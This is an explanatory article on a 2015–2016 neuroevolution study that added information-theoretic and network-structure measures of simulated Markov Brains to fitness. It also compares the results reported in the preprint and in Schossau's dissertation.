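# Rewarding measures of brain function in neuroevolution: the study by Schossau, Adami and Hintze

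## Evolving artificial brains and why the process gets stuck

Neuroevolution produces artificial neural networks by mutation and selection over many generations. The researcher scores each network on a task, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Nobody has to design the wiring, but a well-known weakness of the method is that the population often gets stuck on a mediocre solution.

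*Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2015) proposes a remedy. The three researchers, at Michigan State University, evolved small simulated brains and rewarded them both for how well they did a task and for a "neuro-correlate", a number measured on the brain itself, such as how much information it holds about its surroundings or how densely it is wired. A neuro-correlate tends to go with good brain function, but it is not the task score. They tried eight neuro-correlates on two tasks and concluded that well-chosen ones can help evolution find the best solutions. They posted the paper as a preprint in November 2015, and it was published as article 6 in the 2016 volume of *Entropy* (volume 18).

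Schossau, Adami and Hintze argued for evolving intelligence because fifty years of AI research had shown, above all, that complex cognitive systems are extremely hard to design. They granted the success of chess programs and self-driving cars, but nobody had designed a brain to rival even the smallest vertebrate's. Trivial pictures could fool the image-recognition networks of the day, which suggested to them that the networks were sophisticated look-up tables with very little understanding. Evolution, however, has produced human-level intelligence at least once. They made this argument in 2015, years before today's large language models. Even then, the last point showed only that evolution can succeed given a planet and a few billion years, a far larger scale than a population of 100 on a computer.

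Schossau's doctoral dissertation, *Evolution of Decision-Making Systems* (2017), which includes the study as a chapter, gives a more practical reason. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how much each connection contributed to a wrong output. This works well when each output has its own right answer. A walking robot or a checkers player produces a long string of outputs, and often only the final result is clearly good or bad, but selection can work with that result alone.

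### The search and its traps

The search procedure is a genetic algorithm. Schossau and colleagues took nearly all their settings from Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, and those settings make a concrete example:

1. Start with 100 genomes. Each is a string of numbers between 0 and 255, at first random and 5,000 numbers long, and a program translates it into a brain.
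2. Test every brain on the task. Its performance *w* is the fraction of 80 trials that it gets right.
3. Convert performance into fitness, the number that selection acts on. Marstaller and colleagues used $1.1^{80(2w-1)}$, so each success multiplies fitness by 1.1 and each failure divides it by 1.1. Turning one failure into a success raises fitness by 21%.
4. Draw 100 parents for the next generation, each genome's chance being proportional to its fitness. The best genome has no guaranteed place.
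5. Copy the parents with mutations. Each number has a 0.5% chance of giving way to a random one. Now and then a copy also loses a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers, or gains a duplicate of one. Then return to step 2, for 10,000 generations.

Genomes do not mix, so every brain has one parent. At the end of a run, researchers can therefore trace a single chain of ancestors, called the line of descent, from an evolved brain back to the random genome at the start.

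Biologists picture this kind of search as a fitness landscape, an image Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Every possible genome is a point on a map, similar genomes lie close together, and height is fitness. Selection moves a population uphill, so it can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the brain worse although a much better brain exists further away. To reach that brain, the population would have to cross a valley of lower fitness. Step 4 makes this unlikely because a genome that has gone downhill leaves fewer offspring, and its line will probably die out before a second mutation can raise its fitness above where it started.

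Evolution can also stall on flat parts of the fitness landscape, where mutations don't change fitness. For example, a mutation might give a brain a gate that stores whether a sensor was on one step ago. If nothing connects the stored bit to the motors, the brain behaves as before. A later mutation could make that connection and turn the bit into an advantage, but until then the first mutation is neutral, and its survival depends on chance (biologists call this drift). In standard theory, a new neutral mutation in a population of 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually spreading to every member, and otherwise it disappears.

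The stored bit does not affect performance, but it may raise a neuro-correlate, such as a measure of how much the brain remembers or how its parts work together. If that measure counts towards fitness, the mutation is no longer neutral. It leaves more copies, which last longer, so the second mutation has more time to appear. Schossau and colleagues hoped that this would let populations go around the valleys.

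Researchers had tried other ways to keep evolution from getting stuck, including keeping the population diverse, splitting it into islands, rewarding novel behaviour instead of good behaviour, and rewriting the fitness function. Schossau and colleagues object that maintaining diversity and rewarding novelty can take a lot of computation, and that a rewritten fitness function only suits the problem it was written for. Their own proposal also changes the fitness function, but the term it adds is supposed to describe working brains in general, so the same term could serve many tasks.

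### Markov Brains

Schossau, Adami and Hintze evolved Markov Brains, which are networks of on/off nodes connected by logic gates. In the block-catching experiments of Marstaller and colleagues, each brain has 16 nodes: four sensors, two motors and ten internal nodes. At each time step, the environment sets the sensors, all the gates read their input nodes at once, and each gate writes new values to its output nodes. The two motor nodes then determine whether the agent moves left, moves right or stays still. A brain can retain information between steps if a gate writes to an internal node that it or another gate reads at the next step.

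A truth table fixes what a gate does. Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Brains*, a technical introduction to the method, give the example of a gate with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is on only if both inputs are on (AND), and the second is on if exactly one of them is (XOR):

| Inputs that are on | Outputs that go on |
|---|---|
| neither | neither |
| only the first | only the second |
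| only the second | only the second |
| both | only the first |

Some Markov Brains have probabilistic gates, whose tables give the probability of each output. Schossau and colleagues allowed only deterministic gates, so the same inputs to a gate always give the same outputs.

The genome is a string of bytes, and a gene begins wherever 42 and 213 appear consecutively. The next two bytes set the number of inputs and outputs, from one to four of each. The bytes after that select which nodes the gene's gate reads and writes, and the rest of the gene fills in the truth table. In one example from Marstaller and colleagues, a gene specifies three inputs and two outputs, reading nodes 1, 2 and 3 and writing nodes 3 and 4. With deterministic logic, the gate's table has eight rows, one for each pattern of inputs. Because the gate both reads and writes node 3, it can pass a bit to itself from one step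 to the next.

The start signal is arbitrary, and the 42 is a reference to Douglas Adams. Hintze and colleagues report that later software keeps 42 and 213 for probabilistic gates and uses 43 and 212 for deterministic ones. A given pair of bytes occurs by chance only once in 65,536 positions on average, so Marstaller and colleagues put four start signals in each initial genome to help evolution start.

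This encoding makes neutral mutations very common. Every gene reserves 256 positions for its truth table, but a small gate uses only a few of them. Changes to the rest have no effect, at least until a later mutation gives the gate more inputs. Duplicating a whole gene also usually has no effect at first. The proposed remedy therefore has plenty of neutral variation to work on.

### The two tasks

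The block-catching task uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells whose left and right edges join up. The agent sits on the bottom row and can move one cell sideways per step. Blocks fall one at a time, and each moves one cell down and one cell sideways per step, keeping the same direction throughout its fall. The agent must catch blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide, and touching a single cell counts as a catch. The 80 trials cover every combination of 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions.

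The task is hard because the agent's vision is limited. It has four sensors that look straight up, two on each side of a two-cell gap. Falling blocks can produce eight sensor patterns, and only three of them identify the size of the block. If both inner sensors are on and both outer ones are off, the block is large. If one inner sensor is the only sensor on, the block is small. The other five patterns are ambiguous. A small block right above the gap leaves all four sensors off, just as an empty column of air does. No single pattern shows which way a block is drifting. To work out where it will land, the brain has to compare readings from at least two moments, so it must store the earlier one, which a brain that only reacts to its current input can't do.

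The task is also hard for evolution. Schossau and colleagues report that in earlier work only about 10% of populations reached the optimum, and the others usually got stuck at around 80% of it. Marstaller and colleagues counted 18 perfect results in 200 runs. Because evolution can solve the task but usually doesn't, it is a good task for looking for an improvement.

The second task involves no body or environment. The brain runs for 500 updates, receives a single input bit that alternates between 0 and 1, and must output a sequence of bits that looks random. Schossau and colleagues compressed the output with the Lempel-Ziv-Welch algorithm, which builds a dictionary of chunks that have already appeared and writes one symbol per recognised chunk. The score is the number of symbols, which is higher for irregular sequences because they break into many short chunks instead of a few long ones.

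The gates are deterministic, so the brain has no source of noise, which would make an unpredictable sequence trivial to generate. The irregularity has to come from the brain's own computation. A purely reactive brain can only output a constant or copy the alternation of its input. Three nodes of memory plus the input bit allow 16 states, so a brain of that size must start repeating itself after at most 16 steps. To score high, a brain needs more memory and a way to step through its states without an obvious pattern. Psychologists give people a similar task to test working memory and study conditions such as dementia.

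### The correlations behind the idea

In earlier experiments, several neuro-correlates had already risen alongside performance, although nobody rewarded them. Marstaller and colleagues measured representation (R), the information that a brain's internal states carry about the environment beyond what its sensors show at that moment. At the end of their 200 block-catching runs, R and performance had a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that the two put the runs in the same order, 0 that they are unrelated). They also evolved 200 populations of more conventional neural networks, which use weighted sums in place of logic gates. For these, the correlation was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the best network got 77 of the 80 trials right. The link between R and performance therefore seems to depend on what the brain is made of. Marstaller and colleagues guess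 that the conventional networks have trouble forming memories.

*Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) studied integrated information in agents that evolved to cross a maze. Integrated information is roughly the information that a network processes as a whole beyond what its parts process separately. The maze was a series of walls, each with one door. A signal inside each doorway indicated whether the next door lay to the right, and it vanished as soon as the agent stepped out, so using it took one bit of memory. Over 64 runs, each with 300 genomes and 50,000 generations, final performance had a rank correlation of 0.94 with integrated information in the most integrated part of the brain. The correlation was 0.78 for atomic integrated information (Φ_atomic), a version that is easier to compute and treats every node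 as a separate part.

The runs fell into two groups, those that had evolved to use the door signal and those that hadn't. Much of the impressive correlation may therefore come from one event, the appearance of a bit of memory, which would raise both numbers at once.

In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) repeated the maze experiment with 126 runs of 60,000 generations. The correlation across runs fell to 0.79, and within single runs it varied widely around a mean of 0.69. A plot of the data showed why. Each level of performance had a sharp minimum of integrated information, which rose with performance, but no maximum. Brains could gain extra complexity without any change in performance, and this simulation did not penalize them for it. A nearly optimal agent that the researchers had designed by hand was just above the minimum.

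How much integration a brain needs also depends on its task. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity*, evolved brains with two sensors and at most four internal nodes on four versions of block-catching, with 50 lines of descent for each and 60,000 generations. Task 1 needs the least memory and Task 4 the most. The last column gives the correlation between performance and integrated information along a line of descent, averaged over the 50. (They used a newer and more elaborate definition of integrated information than Φ_atomic, so the numbers do not carry over directly.)

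| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final performance | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 |

Brains evolved significantly more integration in Task 4 than in Task 1, even though they performed worse in Task 4. In Task 1, 13 lines of descent ended with perfect performance, and 7 of those 13 final brains had no integrated information. One of these 7 lines had evolved some and then lost it, and its performance jumped with that loss, which a reward for integration would have penalised.

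The same experiment also provides the best hint that such a reward could work. Among brains from all generations that performed Task 1 perfectly, the integrated ones came in 341 functionally different versions and the others in only 60. Albantakis and colleagues infer that integrated networks can reach more alternative solutions through neutral mutations. If so, rewarding integration might give a population more ways off a local peak.

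None of this shows that rewarding a measure will improve performance, because in all four studies selection acted on performance alone and the measures changed as a by-product. If fitness depends directly on a measure, selection favours whatever raises it most easily, and the results of Joshi and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to add integrated information without helping with the task. The relationship between a measure and performance can also change direction with the task. Predictive information, here the information that sensor states carry about motor states one step later, correlated positively with performance in the maze of Edlund and colleagues. In block-catching it first rose and then fell as Markov Brains improved, because their actions came to depend more on memory and less on the latest input.

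Schossau and colleagues point out that a neuro-correlate that simply predicted performance would be useless as an extra reward, since selection already acts on performance. A very high correlation with performance is therefore not a reason to choose a measure. The measure has to respond to changes that don't yet improve performance but will later, and researchers can't distinguish those from changes that never will by looking at a correlation at the end of a run. To test a measure, they have to reward it in one set of runs, leave it out of another, and compare the two sets on task score alone.

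## The eight measures and how they were added to fitness

Schossau and colleagues ran this comparison for eight measures. Four describe the brain's genome or wiring, so a program can calculate them without running the brain. The other four are amounts of information, and calculating them requires a recording of the brain at work.

### Genome length and wiring

Potential brain size is the length of the genome. A longer genome has room for more genes and therefore more gates. A population normally gets this room by chance, when a mutation duplicates a stretch of genome. With a reward for length, the extra stretch raises fitness immediately. Schossau and colleagues call the measure "minimum description length", a term that normally means the length of the shortest program that produces something. They admit that a genome is almost never that short, because it can fill up with "empty tape". They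 decided against counting gates, partly because a duplicated gene adds a gate without changing what the brain does. But a duplicated gene also lengthens the genome, so their measure has the same weakness.

Graph diameter is the longest of all the shortest paths between two nodes. A signal crosses one connection per step, so if the only route from a sensor to a motor runs through two internal nodes, the signal takes three steps to arrive and can interact with newer signals on the way. A large diameter therefore gives the brain a kind of short-term memory. A node that copies its own state at each step can also hold a bit indefinitely, without increasing the diameter.

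The Gamma Index is the share of possible connections that exist, and sparseness is the share that don't. A brain with a quarter of all possible connections has a Gamma Index of 0.25 and a sparseness of 0.75. Several connections between the same two nodes count as one. Schossau and colleagues tried both measures because either more or fewer connections might help. Connections use resources in real brains, and Clune, Mouret and Lipson had found that minimizing connections produces more modular and adaptable networks.

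The two rewards start from unequal positions. A typical random genome encodes the four gates that the researchers planted in it, and each gate connects at most four inputs to four outputs. The gates therefore make at most 64 of the 256 (16 × 16) possible connections. Sparseness starts at 0.75 or higher, so rewarding it mostly penalizes adding connections.

### Representation

The other measures use entropy and mutual information, two quantities from information theory. Entropy, $H(X) = -\sum p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and something that never changes has 0. The conditional entropy $H(X|Y)$ is the average uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known. Mutual information, $I(X:Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

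Representation is a mutual information with the sensors' contribution taken out:

$$R = I(E:M|S) = H(E|S) - H(E|S,M)$$

Here E is the state of the environment, M the state of the brain apart from its sensors, and S the state of the sensors. R is how much an observer who already sees the sensor readings would learn about the environment by also looking inside the brain.

Suppose a block is equally likely to be drifting left or right, the sensors are blank, and one memory bit holds the direction. Reading the memory removes the observer's 1 bit of uncertainty, so R is 1 bit. If the sensors already show the direction, the same memory bit adds no information, and R is 0. Marstaller and colleagues give the example of a digital camera. Its stored picture matches the scene very well, but its sensor chip fully determines that picture, so the camera has no representations in this sense. But a brain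 that stores an earlier sensor reading has an R above 0 if comparing that reading with the current one reveals the direction, even when neither reading does so by itself.

To calculate R, the experimenter has to decide what counts as the state of the environment. The block-catching task has 1,600 possible situations, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four bits: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is left or right of the agent, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters. The sensors always reveal the first bit, so R can be at most 3 bits.

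The brain has access to these facts only through its sensors, so it could not calculate its own R. Only an observer who knows the true state of the environment can do that, which is why Schossau and colleagues say that R is not strictly a neuro-correlate. In a simulation the true state is always available, and calculating R takes little computation. R is a problematic general-purpose reward, however, because the size, position and direction of the block are exactly what an agent needs to know in this task. Rewarding R therefore builds information about the task into the fitness function in a way that the other measures don't, and a new task would need a new list of facts.

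R also depends on the time lag between the brain state and the environment it is compared with. Marstaller and colleagues compared the brain's current state with the environment one, two and three steps earlier. R was higher at one step back than in the present, peaked at two steps, and fell at three. The brain therefore holds some information about the recent past that R misses when it is calculated from the present environment.

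### Integrated information

Integrated information (Φ) measures how much information is lost when a network is divided into parts. To calculate it, one adds up how uncertain each part's present state remains when only that part's next state is known, then subtracts how uncertain the whole network's present state remains when its whole next state is known. Exact Φ uses the division that loses the least information, after a correction for the sizes of the parts.

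Finding that weakest point means checking every possible division. Edlund and colleagues note that 3 nodes have 5 divisions, 10 nodes have 115,975, and 16 nodes have about 10 billion. For 24 nodes the number is about $4.5 \times 10^{17}$. An evolutionary run of 10,000 generations tests a million brains, and each would need its own search. Schossau and colleagues call the exact calculation cumbersome at 16 nodes and essentially infeasible above 24. Edlund and colleagues could calculate exact values in the maze experiment because the brains had only 12 nodes and they measured one ancestor every 500 generations.

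Atomic integrated information avoids the search by always dividing the network into single nodes:

$$\Phi_{\text{atomic}} = \sum_i H(X^{(i)}_t|X^{(i)}_{t+1}) - H(X_t|X_{t+1})$$

$X^{(i)}_t$ is the current state of node i, and $X_t$ is the current state of the whole network. For example, two nodes might start in random states. If each copies the other, a node's next state gives no information about its own current state, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per node, or 2 bits in total. The next state of the whole network determines both current states, which leaves 0 bits, so Φ_atomic is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each node copies itself, its own next state determines its current state, so Φ_atomic is 0.

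With two nodes there is only one way to divide the network, so Φ_atomic equals exact Φ. The two can differ in larger networks. If four nodes form two separate pairs, and the nodes in each pair copy each other, exact Φ is 0 because the pairs don't affect each other, but Φ_atomic is 4 bits. Φ_atomic measures integration somewhere in the network, but it can't distinguish one integrated brain from a collection of unrelated circuits. A population could therefore gain the reward by evolving circuits that don't help with the task.

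Schossau and colleagues call Φ_atomic a very good approximation. Edlund and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, describe it more cautiously as neither an upper nor a lower bound on Φ. They also show that it combines the information the network processes over time, beyond what its nodes process separately, with the correlation between the nodes' states at a single moment. Two nodes that copy the same random signal therefore get a Φ_atomic of 1 bit, although neither affects the other. In the maze, Φ_atomic and the correlation at a single moment each had a rank correlation of 0.78 with performance, compared with 0.55 for the part that measures processing over time.

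### Predictive information

Predictive information is the mutual information between something now and something one step later. Schossau and colleagues tried two versions, one from sensors to later sensors and one from sensors to later motors:

$$PI_{ss} = I(S_t:S_{t+1}), \qquad PI_{sa} = I(S_t:A_{t+1})$$

The sensor-to-sensor version of predictive information, $H(S_{t+1}) - H(S_{t+1}|S_t)$, depends on how an agent moves through the world. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, call its two terms diversity and compliance. An agent standing still in an empty place scores 0 because its readings are predictable but never vary. An agent moving at random gets varied readings but can't predict them. Agents whose readings are both varied and predictable score highest. In *Predictive information and explorative behavior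 of autonomous robots* (2008), Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues found that the measure peaked for a two-wheeled robot in an arena with obstacles when the robot both explored and responded to its surroundings. They suggested that robots could use the measure as a goal for developing such behaviour. In *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011), Adami wrote that predictive information should rise as a robot learns to behave well, but that it was not clear whether maximizing it would produce good behaviour.

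The sensor-to-motor version measures how strongly the latest sensor reading determines the next action. A higher value is better for a purely reactive agent, but both tasks in this study require memory, so maximizing it is a doubtful goal here. Edlund and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent that navigates entirely by memory, in which any link between sensors and motors would be accidental.

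Two of the eight measures make little sense in the random-number task. Schossau and colleagues left out R because the task has no environment to represent. The sensor-to-sensor version of predictive information is always 1 bit, because the only input is a bit that alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the brain does. Every brain therefore gets the same bonus, and selection can't act on it.

### The fitness formula

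For a single measure κ, fitness is

$$\omega = 1.1^{\alpha} \times \left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa_{\max}} + 1\right)$$

where α is performance and $\kappa_{\max}$ is the highest value that the measure could theoretically take. In block-catching, α is the number of blocks out of 80 that the agent handles correctly. The bonus in brackets lies between 1 and 2. The formula extends to several measures at once by multiplying their bonuses, but the researchers used one at a time.

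If an agent handles 60 blocks correctly and has $\kappa/\kappa_{\max} = 0.2$, a mutation that raises this ratio to 0.5 increases the bonus from 1.2 to 1.5 and multiplies fitness by 1.25. The agent would have to handle about 2.3 more blocks correctly to gain as much from performance ($\ln 1.25/\ln 1.1$). The largest possible bonus doubles fitness, which is equivalent to handling about 7.3 more blocks correctly. These numbers are calculations from the formula, not results. The block equivalents would be half as large with the scoring of Marstaller and colleagues, in which correcting one mistake moved the exponent by two.

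The bonus depends heavily on $\kappa_{\max}$. The definitions give the limits below for a block-catching brain with 16 nodes and a genome of at most 20,000 bytes.

| Measure | What it is calculated from | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Potential brain size | genome | 20,000 bytes |
| Graph diameter | wiring | 15 connections |
| Gamma Index | wiring | 1 |
| Sparseness | wiring | 1 |
| R | recording of the brain and the environment | 3 bits |
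| Φ_atomic | recording of all nodes | 16 bits |
| Sensor to later sensor | recording of the sensors | 3 bits |
| Sensor to later motor | recording of sensors and motors | 2 bits |

With these limits, going from 0 to 1 bit of R raises fitness by a third, equivalent to about three blocks. The same step in Φ_atomic raises it by a sixteenth, or about two thirds of a block. Comparing the measures therefore partly compares their scales, and a good measure could fail because brains in practice never get near its theoretical maximum.

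### How the bonus is supposed to help

Suppose a mutation leaves performance unchanged but raises $\kappa/\kappa_{\max}$ from 0.2 to 0.25. The bonus then raises fitness by about 4%. By the standard formula from population genetics, the mutation has about an 8 in 100 chance of spreading through a population of 100, compared with 1 in 100 without the bonus. Further mutations can then build on it. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, later tested why rewarding R works and also attributed the benefit to the dynamics of evolution.

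The bonus can outweigh a small loss in performance. A mutation that reduces the number of correct blocks by two but raises $\kappa/\kappa_{\max}$ from 0.2 to 0.5 still increases fitness by about 3%, so a population could pass through a small dip in performance on the way to a better strategy. However, an agent with 73 correct blocks and the full bonus also has a slightly higher fitness than a perfect agent with no bonus, so selection would favor the agent that is worse at the task.

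All this depends on the measure being able to change independently of performance. Schossau and colleagues argue that R can, because an agent may represent an approaching threat and fail to respond to it, and another may do well by reacting to its sensors without representing anything. They argue similarly for Φ_atomic, since a brain may integrate information without acting on the result.

### Adding, multiplying or keeping the goals apart

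Researchers had combined predictive information with a task reward before. Prokopenko and colleagues included it in the fitness of a simulated snake robot in 2006, and Zahedi and colleagues report that the robot moved more robustly than one evolved for distance alone. Zahedi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which improves a single controller by trial and error instead of breeding a population. They multiplied the sensor-to-sensor version of predictive information by a fixed weight and added it to the task reward.

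Their clearest gain came from a six-legged robot that had to climb out of a trap and got no task reward until it was outside. They measured how many rounds of learning it took to escape reliably, with the weight set so that the bonus was about 1% of the task reward:

| Height of the wall | Rounds without the bonus | Rounds with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| no wall | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
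| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The robots with the bonus learned to escape much sooner but ended up performing no better than the others, or worse. The bonus made no difference in an ordinary walking task, and when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, it sped up early learning without a significant gain. Rewarding diversity alone worked at least as well as rewarding predictive information in every experiment, so the predictability half of the measure did not seem to help. Zahedi and colleagues advised against simply adding the two rewards. They suggested shrinking the weight over time or combining the rewards non-linearly, for example by multiplying them.

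Schossau and colleagues chose multiplication, which they say emphasises both beneficial and harmful mutations. It also makes a given bonus equivalent to the same number of correct blocks at every level of performance. $1.1^{\alpha}$ is about 45 at 40 correct blocks and about 2,050 at a perfect 80, so adding a fixed 100 points would more than triple the fitness of the weaker agent but raise that of the perfect one by only 5%. The multiplied bonus does not shrink over time, however, so it can still lead a population away from the best performance at the end of a run. The two studies also differ in their learning methods, tasks and robots, so comparing them can't show whether multiplying is better than adding.

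A third option is to keep the goals separate. In multi-objective optimization, one brain beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose one agent has 75 correct blocks and $\kappa/\kappa_{\max} = 0.1$, and another has 60 correct blocks and $\kappa/\kappa_{\max} = 0.6$. Neither beats the other, so the method would keep both. Under the product formula, the first agent has almost three times the fitness of the second, and the second agent's line would probably die out soon. Schossau and colleagues describe their product as a simple form of multi-objective optimization, and suggest that a measure that conflicts with performance in their formula might still be useful if the goals stayed separate.

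## Which measures helped in the two tasks

In each task, Schossau and colleagues ran the whole evolutionary experiment 128 times for each measure. These independent runs are called replicates. They kept the settings of Marstaller and colleagues (100 brains, 10,000 generations and a mutation rate of 0.005 per byte), except that duplications and deletions were equally likely, at 5% each. Fitness combined performance with one measure at a time, except in 128 control runs per task, where it depended on performance alone. Block-catching had nine conditions and the random-number task had eight, because R is undefined in the random-number task, for a total of 2,176 runs.

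The researchers compared one brain from each run, the ancestor on the line of descent three generations before the end. Going back three generations avoids many of the mutations that selection has not had time to remove from the final population. The researchers compared the brains by task score, without the bonus.

The preprint and Schossau's dissertation describe the same experiments but differ on which measures helped. Only the dissertation includes statistical tests of average performance, so it is the better place to start.

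### The results with statistical tests

Schossau, Adami and Hintze found that rewarding three of the eight measures significantly improved average performance in block-catching: the Gamma Index (p < 0.0001), Φ_atomic and graph diameter (both p < 0.05). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the reward had no effect. Populations rewarded for these three measures also adapted faster. Rewarding sensor-to-sensor predictive information (p < 0.01) or sparseness (p < 0.05) made performance significantly worse than in the control runs. In the random-number task, rewarding the Gamma Index, Φ_atomic or graph diameter again improved performance (p < 0.01).

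Rewarding R did not significantly improve performance, which is surprising because R has the most information about the task built into it. Its bonus may have been too small. In the charts of the final block-catching brains, the scale for R goes up to about 1 bit, so the bonus was probably worth no more than about three correct blocks. The scale for Φ_atomic goes up to 8 bits, which would be worth more than four blocks.

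Rewarding potential brain size didn't make a significant difference either, probably because genomes can grow so easily. Growing from 5,000 bytes to the maximum of 20,000 takes about 40 duplications, and none of them has to contain a working gate. Once every genome is at the maximum, all brains get the same bonus, so it no longer affects selection.

The p-values indicate that a difference is probably real, but they don't measure its size. In the random-number task, the difference can't be very large. The compression algorithm turns an output of 500 identical bits into 32 symbols, and it never produces more than about 121 from an output of that length. Schossau plots the average scores on a scale from 95 to 120, so even the worst condition did far better than a simple repeating output, and the best beat the worst by at most about 25 symbols.

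Schossau, Adami and Hintze also counted the block-catching brains that got all 80 trials right, because the method is meant to reach the optimum and the average score can rise without any brain reaching it. Rewarding the Gamma Index produced perfect brains most reliably, and significantly more often than the control. The chart of these counts only goes up to 35, so even with the best reward, at least about 93 of the 128 populations fell short of the optimum.

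With 128 runs per condition, this test can only detect large effects. If about 10% of control runs reach the optimum, as in the earlier work, the control condition produces about 13 perfect brains. Another condition would then need about 25 to be significantly better at the usual 5% level, or 4 or fewer to be significantly worse. An increase from 13 to 20 would be useful in practice but would not be significant. The lack of a significant result for R is therefore weak evidence that R doesn't help. Later experiments tested R with many more runs.

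A useless reward could also appear to help by chance. The two tasks together involve 15 comparisons of average performance. If none of the rewards had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 54% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A common correction divides this threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.003. Schossau, Adami and Hintze don't mention a correction, and only the Gamma Index in block-catching is clearly below the lower threshold. But Φ_atomic and graph diameter were significant in both tasks, which would rarely happen by chance, so the evidence for them is stronger than their individual p-values suggest.

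### What changed between the versions

In the results section of their preprint, *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze report that five of the eight measures improved block-catching. Potential brain size and sparseness worked best, and the Gamma Index did worse than the control. This doesn't match their conclusion, where they recommend the Gamma Index and advise against using sparseness unless it has already proved useful for the problem at hand.

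The table compares the accounts of block-catching. The preprint's conclusion covers both tasks at once.

| Measure | Preprint, results | Preprint, conclusion | Dissertation, results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ_atomic | helped | helped | helped |
| Graph diameter | helped | helped | helped |
| Gamma Index | worse than control | helped | helped, with the lowest p-value |
| R | helped | helped | no significant effect |
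| Potential brain size | one of the two best | not mentioned | no significant effect |
| Sparseness | one of the two best | less useful than the Gamma Index | worse than control |
| Sensor to later sensor | did not help | harmful | worse than control |
| Sensor to later motor | did not help | harmful | no significant effect |

Only Φ_atomic and graph diameter helped in all three accounts. The accounts might differ on R only because of an added statistical test, since an average can be higher than the control's without being significantly higher. Adding a test can't explain why sparseness went from one of the best rewards to a harmful one while the Gamma Index moved the other way.

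One possible explanation is that somebody swapped the labels of the Gamma Index and sparseness conditions in the block-catching data. In the preprint's random-number task, the Gamma Index already helped and sparseness hurt, which matches the dissertation's conclusions about density. But a swap would not explain why potential brain size no longer ranked at the top, and Schossau gives no reason for any of the changes. The dissertation also keeps the preprint's statement that the effects of the Gamma Index and sparseness depend on the task. That statement fits the old results, but in the new ones the Gamma Index helped in both tasks.

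The journal version of *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* came out between the preprint and the dissertation, and its reference list hints that it has the revised results. The last entry is a 2001 paper by Knowles, Watson and Corne on escaping local optima by splitting one goal into several. Schossau cites that paper in the dissertation's discussion of multiple goals, but the matching passage of the preprint doesn't cite it. The researchers could have added the reference without changing the results, so it is safest to attribute the five improvements to the preprint and the three to the dissertation.

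The dissertation's results and conclusion also differ on which version of predictive information was significantly harmful. Schossau names the sensor-to-sensor version in the results and the sensor-to-motor version in the conclusion. Both statements could be correct, because the results section discusses average performance and the conclusion refers to the number of perfect brains. A reward could reduce one without significantly reducing the other.

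The conclusion also claims that both versions had a negative effect on finding perfect brains in both tasks, which is harder to make sense of. The chart it cites covers only block-catching. Selection also can't act on the sensor-to-sensor version in the random-number task, so rewarding it there should only amount to a second control.

Schossau suggests that two other forms of predictive information, which the study did not test, might work better in tasks that require memory. One would use a delay of more than one step. The other would measure how much information the sensors give about the current action beyond what the previous action gives.

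### Selecting on a measure alone

Rewarding a measure might help simply because raising it makes a brain better at the task. For example, an agent might have to move well to know a lot about the falling block. To check this, Schossau and colleagues repeated the experiments with selection on each measure alone, without counting performance.

In both tasks, every measure rose when selection favoured it. Performance in the random-number task hardly changed, except for a very small effect when Schossau, Adami and Hintze selected for Φ_atomic. They explain that a brain can only have a Φ_atomic above zero if information flows through it. If nothing controls that flow, the activity is effectively random, and this task rewards random-looking output.

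For block-catching, the researchers describe how the measures changed but don't discuss performance. Their charts suggest that some brains did badly, because the performance scale starts at 20 correct trials for brains selected on a measure alone and at 50 for brains also selected on performance. An agent that avoids every block, whatever its size, gets 40 right.

These runs show that a high R or Φ_atomic is not evidence that a brain is good at its task. Selection for R alone favors brains whose internal nodes carry information about the block, but it doesn't reward connecting those nodes to the motors in a useful way. The improvements in the main experiment therefore depend on selecting for performance as well as for the measure, as the researchers intended.

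But comparing scores at the end of evolution doesn't test their explanation for why the combination works, which is that the bonus preserves mutations until they become useful. The bonus could produce the same scores in another way, for example by favouring bigger changes to the wiring and so leading populations to explore more.

Selecting for one measure also changed others. Rewards that favour connections made genomes longer, and rewarding sparseness made them shorter. Rewarding either Φ_atomic or R also raised the other somewhat. The researchers conjecture that a brain has to integrate information to form representations, even if it never uses them.

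Schossau, Adami and Hintze could not explain how the two versions of predictive information affected each other. Selecting for the sensor-to-motor version raised the sensor-to-sensor version in both tasks, even though the sensor-to-sensor version should be constant in the random-number task. Perhaps the program recorded the sensor nodes after the brain's own gates had written to them. Whatever the reason, the results for predictive information in that task should be treated with particular caution.

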